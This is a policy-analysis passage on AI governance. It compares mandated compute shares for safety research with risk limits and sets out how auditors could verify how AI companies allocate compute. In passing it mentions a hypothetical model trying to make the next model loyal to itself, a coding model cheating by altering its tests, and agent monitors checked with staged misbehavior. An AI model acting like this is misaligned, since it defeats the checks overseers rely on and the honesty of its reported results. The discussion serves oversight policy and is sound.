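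The group's main complaint about fixed shares is that they slow progress mostly at the early, less dangerous stage. Gan's model gives an idea of how large the slowdown could be. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25 percent of compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. Its rule would therefore leave capability research with the equivalent of 10 percent of compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed in Gan's model.

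| | Full speed | 70% for customers, 25% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Months in the first half of the capability range | 15 | 24.4 |
| Months in the second half | 3 | 3.8 |
| Total | 18 | 28.2 |

The rule adds about ten months, but less than one of them falls in the second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger at full speed. By then the company owns so many chips that a small share of them can do a great deal of research. Stretching the second half to nine months would require cutting capability research to the equivalent of about 1.3 percent of compute, and the spillover from safety research alone would exceed that.

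The company could use the early months to learn how to make later models safe. By Gan's formula, a 25 percent safety share over 24 months would cut the danger at the start of the second half to about an eighth of its full-speed level. But the formula depends on his guess about how productive safety research is, and it assumes that early findings still apply to much stronger models. People who doubt either assumption have more reason to prefer a limit that binds late.

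A risk limit also rewards companies for choices that a share does not. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next one loyal to itself. Slowing down would help, but the company needs to withdraw the model and fix the problem, which would also lower its assessed risk. Companies would even have a reason to agree to safer methods that need ten times as much compute.

The government can require fixed shares without agreeing with anyone on the size of the risk. The shares apply equally to every company, so an administration can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes, and a company that bribed officials to ignore a violation would be easier to catch. Risk assessors, by contrast, have to make judgments, and companies would press them for low estimates. Fixed shares can also support research that takes years to pay off, which companies have little reason to fund under a monthly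 ceiling.

Current risk reports suggest that a risk limit would be difficult to enforce without much better reporting. METR's report on the leading companies contained no numerical estimates of risk. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows.

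OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on AI capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on levels that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI better, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Companies would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not name a first level or a starting date. Altman and Brockman then called on November 30 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Such limits would constrain companies only late in development, as critics of fixed shares want, but companies could still spend nothing on safety while they approached a limit.

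The AI Futures Project treats these rules as stages. If the danger was close, a government could begin with a temporary pause that required companies to use all their compute for customers, because this takes little preparation. It could then impose compute shares or the nine-month rule, and move to risk limits once it had competent assessors. The nine-month rule would slow progress less than the shares at low levels of capability and more at high ones, so it would partly fix the timing problem without requiring risk estimates.

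### Spending without results

A minimum share forces a company to use chips, whether or not the work makes anyone safer. A company could meet it with its oldest hardware, as OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team, or with product safety work it would have done anyway. It could also count monitoring. At OpenAI's estimated overhead, monitoring everything would use about 17 percent of a company's compute, so the company would need only another 8 percent to reach a 25 percent minimum. And if experts can't review all the alignment research that a company's AI copies already produce, running more copies adds little.

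ptd's comparison with nuclear power supports this objection. A nuclear plant's owner spends heavily on safety because the plant has to meet safety standards. Regulators check whether the cooling system works, and the cost follows from that.

Nobody can test an alignment method against a superintelligence the way an inspector tests a cooling system, so for now a government may have to regulate companies' effort rather than their results. A company required to use a quarter of its chips for safety also has some reason to get useful results from them. The AI Futures Project would also require companies to publish the work, which would let rivals benefit from any capability research that a company passed off as safety.

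Under the constant-share rules that Gan tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works had little downside unless the research also advanced capability. That exception could matter a lot. In Gan's model, the AI Futures Project's rule would delay the end of the period by about ten months if safety compute were a fifth as useful for capability as ordinary capability research, but by about six months if it were half as useful. The group recommends trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, which would show how much safety research also advances capability.

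### Rivals at home and abroad

Competition can undo a company's own commitments. OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI has also cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. A federal minimum would remove this problem among American companies, because each would know that the others had to give up the same share.

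It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up without new American models to copy. The ten-month delay in Gan's model would use up most of that year. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centers abroad.

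Supporters of acting alone reply that a slowdown would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, and that the lead might be worth little if the models could be stolen. China might also adopt similar rules because it faces the same dangers. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

Lifting a limit on capability research could itself be dangerous. If a company raised capability research from 5 percent of its compute back to 50 percent, that research would get ten times as many chips almost at once. By Gan's square-root rule, it would go about three times as fast, at a time when the models were already more capable than when the limit began. A law could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in steps and keeping the safety minimum in force afterward.

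## How could outsiders check that compute went to safety?

A minimum safety share or a cap on capability research works only if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept to it. They have to find out how much compute the company used and what it was for. The amount is much easier to determine than the purpose.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that outsiders can detect the development of a leading model because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. People can also measure, report and verify computing power, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share and hard to control. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as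 things an inspector could examine. Only a few companies have enough compute to develop a leading model, so there would be few to inspect.

Some evidence about a company's total compute doesn't depend on the company's own reports. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the largest developers use, including chips they rent. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can see whether a job on their chips is training a model or running one. Such evidence could expose a large error in a company's reported total, though probably not an error of a few percent.

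The share of compute that goes to safety depends on how a company counts it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules that depend on compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones, and gives safety 10,000 of the old ones. Safety has 6.7 percent of the chips. If each new chip performs three times as many operations per second as an old one, safety has 4 percent of the computing power. If the company compared the chips by memory instead, and each new chip had one and a half times as much, it could report 5.7 percent. A regulator could remove this choice by fixing the conversion ratios in advance.

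### Research with two purposes

No conversion ratio can settle what an experiment was for, because a good deal of research makes models both safer and stronger:

- A coding model may cheat by changing the tests that its program has to pass. Training it to stop makes it more honest, and also makes it a better programmer.
- Researchers want ways to supervise a model on tasks too hard for people to grade. A method that kept the model honest on such tasks could also let a company train it on problems that have no answer key.
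- Software that lets agents plan and run hundreds of alignment experiments overnight can run hundreds of capability experiments the next night.

These are cases of capability spillover. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that genuine safety research can also advance capability. Better auditing helps with the first problem, but even a company that labels all its research honestly will have some spillover.

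The purpose of a job can also change after it ends. A company might honestly report the agent software as safety work in March, and its capability researchers might adopt it in September. An auditor who checked the March report would have found nothing wrong. One remedy would be to let auditors reopen old reports when a result turns up in a new model's training.

### Larsen and Dean's disclosures

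Larsen and Dean call their scheme of November 2026 "verified compute allocation disclosures". It has four steps.

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also logs the code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor could follow these links from a training run back to its project, even if agents launched most of the steps. When the company runs a model for a customer, it logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also keeps the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this. For each monitor, it logs which jobs the monitor watches.

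Second, the company classifies the jobs and adds them up. It converts different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100, so older chips count for less. AI and people together sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates idle compute, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Third, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows Larsen and Dean's example report and what the same company might report after moving compute away from capability research. The figures are hypothetical.

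| What the compute does | Example report | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean count the 2 percent in the second row as capability research, which brings capability research to 66 percent of all compute in the example. The other research uses 4 percent of all compute, or about 6 percent of research compute, which is close to the share that Anthropic reported for safety in its sample week.

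The report would also explain the method, give the chip conversion ratios, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 of the projects the company didn't count as capability research. The company would choose them at random, with odds proportional to each project's compute, so readers would mostly see the projects that used the most chips.

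Regular reports would show how the shares change, which Anthropic's figures for a single week can't. Larsen and Dean expect the threat of penalties for false statements to make companies check their own figures, since a chief executive and a board would want to be very sure of them.

Fourth, an independent auditor verifies the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the auditor two tasks, which are to confirm that the compute the auditor can see went where the company says it did and that the company has no compute the auditor can't see. Both matter for a cap. In the invented company with 1,000 units, a cap of 15 percent allows 150 units for capability research. If the auditor could account for only 950 units, capability research might be using the missing 50 on top of its 150, a third more than the cap allows, even if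 every log entry were correct.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such an audit, including plans that never mention compute shares. To verify a 14-day ban on using a new model for capability research, for example, an auditor must know which models are running on the company's chips and what they are doing. He wants audits to cover experiments as well as large training runs. If a government delayed only the training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods, and progress could come in a burst once training resumed.

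Companies could misreport, and Larsen and Dean say the basic method isn't robust enough by itself to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to get around the audit. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not the result of a trial, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

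The usefulness of an audit with a 6 percent margin of error depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent. That is 40 percent more chips, which by Gan's square-root rule would make its research about 18 percent faster. Most of a slowdown would remain despite an error of that size. But the error is larger than the whole 4 percent for other research in the example, so an audit good enough to enforce a cap on capability research could be too imprecise to confirm a small safety share. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share could be at most about 16 percent, and the audit would be accurate enough for both purposes.

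### Where to draw the line

Under Larsen and Dean's strict rule, a job counts as capability research if it has any capability benefit. They admit a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as no company can use the remaining compute in ways that greatly advance capability.

The choice of rule can change the reported numbers a lot. Suppose a company spends 10 units on each of five projects, and that 0, 10, 30, 50 and 80 percent of the projects' benefits go to capability. Larsen and Dean's rule, taken literally, counts every project except the first as capability research, so the company would report 10 units of other research. Anthropic counted evenly mixed work as capability research. If the company did the same and assigned each remaining project to whichever side gained more, it would report 30 units of safety research. Splitting each project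 according to its benefits would give 33.

Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capability research. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, this slowdown should happen even if companies adjust or relabel their projects, and the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They note that counting everything a company does as capability research would pass all three tests, but they prefer a narrower definition. It leaves companies compute for safety work and for serving outside customers, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

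Westover and Sheffield ignore work that uses little compute, which saves auditors a lot of effort. If a few hundred large jobs use nearly all the chips, auditors don't need to judge thousands of small experiments. If safety work proves too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest it could lose its exemption and count toward the capability total like other research.

A strict rule suits a cap, which is meant to slow capability research, but it works less well for encouraging safety research. In the example, the projects with 10 and 30 percent capability benefits are mainly safety work, but they would take 20 units from the company's capability budget. Managers would have to choose between them and projects that do more for the next model, and might well cancel the safety projects, possibly including training a coding model not to cheat. Reporting mixed work as a separate category would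 let a regulator treat it strictly under a cap and more generously under a safety minimum.

Auditors also couldn't apply the strict rule literally. Larsen and Dean define the other research as work with "minimal" effects on capability, which allows some effect, and almost any insight into how models work might help someone build a better one. Auditors would need a set of decided cases, as tax inspectors do, so that two companies with the same project got the same answer.

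### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to enforce a safety minimum that depends less on separating safety research from capability research. It thinks regulators would struggle to tell them apart because companies know far more about their own work and most research is probably a mixture. Auditors would instead check that the company had published the code and results of everything it ran on its safety compute, with a few exceptions.

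Requiring companies to publish their safety research removes most of the reward for passing off capability research as safety. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute on a project that makes its models 10 percent cheaper to run. If it keeps the method secret, it gains an advantage over its three rivals. If it has to publish, the rivals get the same saving, and the company has used 10 units that could have gone to safety work it needed. Outsiders could also spot flagrant abuse by reading the published work.

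Publication may make the safety research less useful. A company won't want to run experiments with its newest training code if competitors will see the code, so it may use older or simpler systems. Results from this kind of experiment can be misleading, as Anthropic found when it tried its agents' supervision method on a production model and the earlier result didn't carry over.

To limit this, the group would exempt some code from publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any capability progress. Starting with a small safety minimum would leave time to adjust these exceptions before the government raised the minimum. But each redaction brings back part of the problem that publication was supposed to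 solve, because an auditor has to decide whether the withheld part contains a capability advance.

Publication discourages companies from seeking spillover, but it also has a drawback for everyone, because all the companies get the spillover that remains. Under the group's minimums, which leave 5 percent of compute for capability research and give 25 percent to safety, its spillover assumption amounts to 0.2 units of capability research for each unit of safety research. The next table shows how much capability research each of three companies with 100 units of compute in effect does, assuming that their safety findings help all three equally and don't overlap.

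| Case | Spillover per unit of safety research | Effective capability research per company |
|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its results secret | 0.2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The same, but companies favor safety projects that help capability | 0.5 | 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 |
| All publish, with the same projects as in the first case | 0.2 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| All publish, and drop most projects that help capability | 0.05 | 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 |

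With three companies, publication slows capability progress only if it cuts the spillover into capabilities from each unit of safety research to less than a third of what it would be if the research were kept secret. If the companies' findings overlapped heavily, a smaller cut would be enough. Published work would also be available in China, which weakens the case for publication if a slowdown is meant to reduce risk without losing a lead.

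The group considers another method competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by building the findings into its leading models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on that gain. To test a finding, an auditor could train two small models, one with it and one without, and estimate how much ordinary capability research would produce the same improvement. This method would keep production code private, but judging the value of research is much harder than checking whether a company has published its files.

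Publication also suits some safety uses better than others. Publishing alignment methods lets other laboratories test them and apply them to their own models. But if a company published its test questions, later models might learn the answers during training. Publishing a security flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers, and a treaty inspectorate wouldn't want the weaknesses of its equipment made public. The group's rule would need delays or exceptions for the last three cases, or would have to apply mainly to alignment research.

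### Who audits, and what they may publish

The first arrangements for outside evaluators suggest that companies will bargain hard over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators working inside them could publish. Weeks earlier, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

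Anthropic disputed part of this account. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both companies also choose their own reviewers, which worries some of the experts Reuters consulted.

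Compute totals should be easier to publish than tests of a model, because a few percentages reveal few technical secrets. Rivals could still use them to tell when a company had begun a large training run. Lifland thinks public reports are desirable but not essential, since an auditor could give the figures to a regulator instead. That would be enough to enforce a law, but it would help less with a voluntary slowdown, in which each company wants to see that the others have slowed down too.

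Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its risk assessment teams. If the evaluators repeated the company's July calculation from the raw logs and published their result, outsiders would learn how far an independent classification differs from the company's. That difference would be a better guide to the likely error than any estimate made in advance.

### What a verified total leaves out

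Reports like these would have answered some questions about OpenAI's 2023 pledge. If OpenAI had logged its jobs by project and converted its chips to a common unit, an auditor could have added up the compute the Superalignment team received and compared it with any schedule for providing it. The auditor couldn't have determined from those records whether making ChatGPT safer counted toward the pledge, because that depended on what OpenAI had promised.

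A verified total would say much less about how a company divides its safety share. Larsen and Dean designed their categories to separate capability research from everything else, so the four safety uses are scattered among them:

| Safety use | Where its compute would probably appear |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Other research, or capability research if it also makes models stronger |
| Evaluation | Tests of models in either research category, depending on their purpose; monitoring of customers under screening for misuse |
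| Defense | Mostly serving customers, when outside defenders use the model |
| Coordination | Serving customers or other research |

Compute that a water utility uses to find flaws in its software would appear in the same row as compute for writing advertisements. A company could therefore double the compute it gives to defenders without changing its reported safety work. Conversely, the row for other research may include work that isn't for safety, such as training a small model to sort customer complaints.

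The descriptions of 30 random projects would help a little. If alignment research took 40 percent of the compute for other research, about 12 of the 30 would be alignment projects, but the number could easily range from 7 to 17 by chance. A use that took 10 percent would be missing from about one report in 25. Over a year, 26 reports would give 780 descriptions, enough to estimate the alignment share to within about 3.5 percentage points if the division stayed steady and most of the descriptions covered different projects. In a 12-month crunch time, this estimate would come too late to correct a bad division.

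An auditor could learn more from the logs about monitoring, because each monitor's entry identifies the jobs it watches. The auditor could calculate what share of a company's agent work ran under a monitor and how much compute the monitors used per unit of that work. A company that claimed to monitor all its agents would have to show that each one was linked to a monitor. The auditor would still need a separate test, with staged misbehavior, to learn whether the monitors caught anything.

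A simple addition to Larsen and Dean's scheme would be to label each safety project with one of the four uses, and to count compute for approved outside defenders separately from compute for other customers. Auditors could check these labels less strictly than they check which compute went to capability research, since a company has little to gain from mislabeling an evaluation project as alignment research. The labels would show, for example, that a company had put 70 percent of its safety compute into monitoring and almost none into alignment. Experts would still have to read the alignment work to judge its quality.
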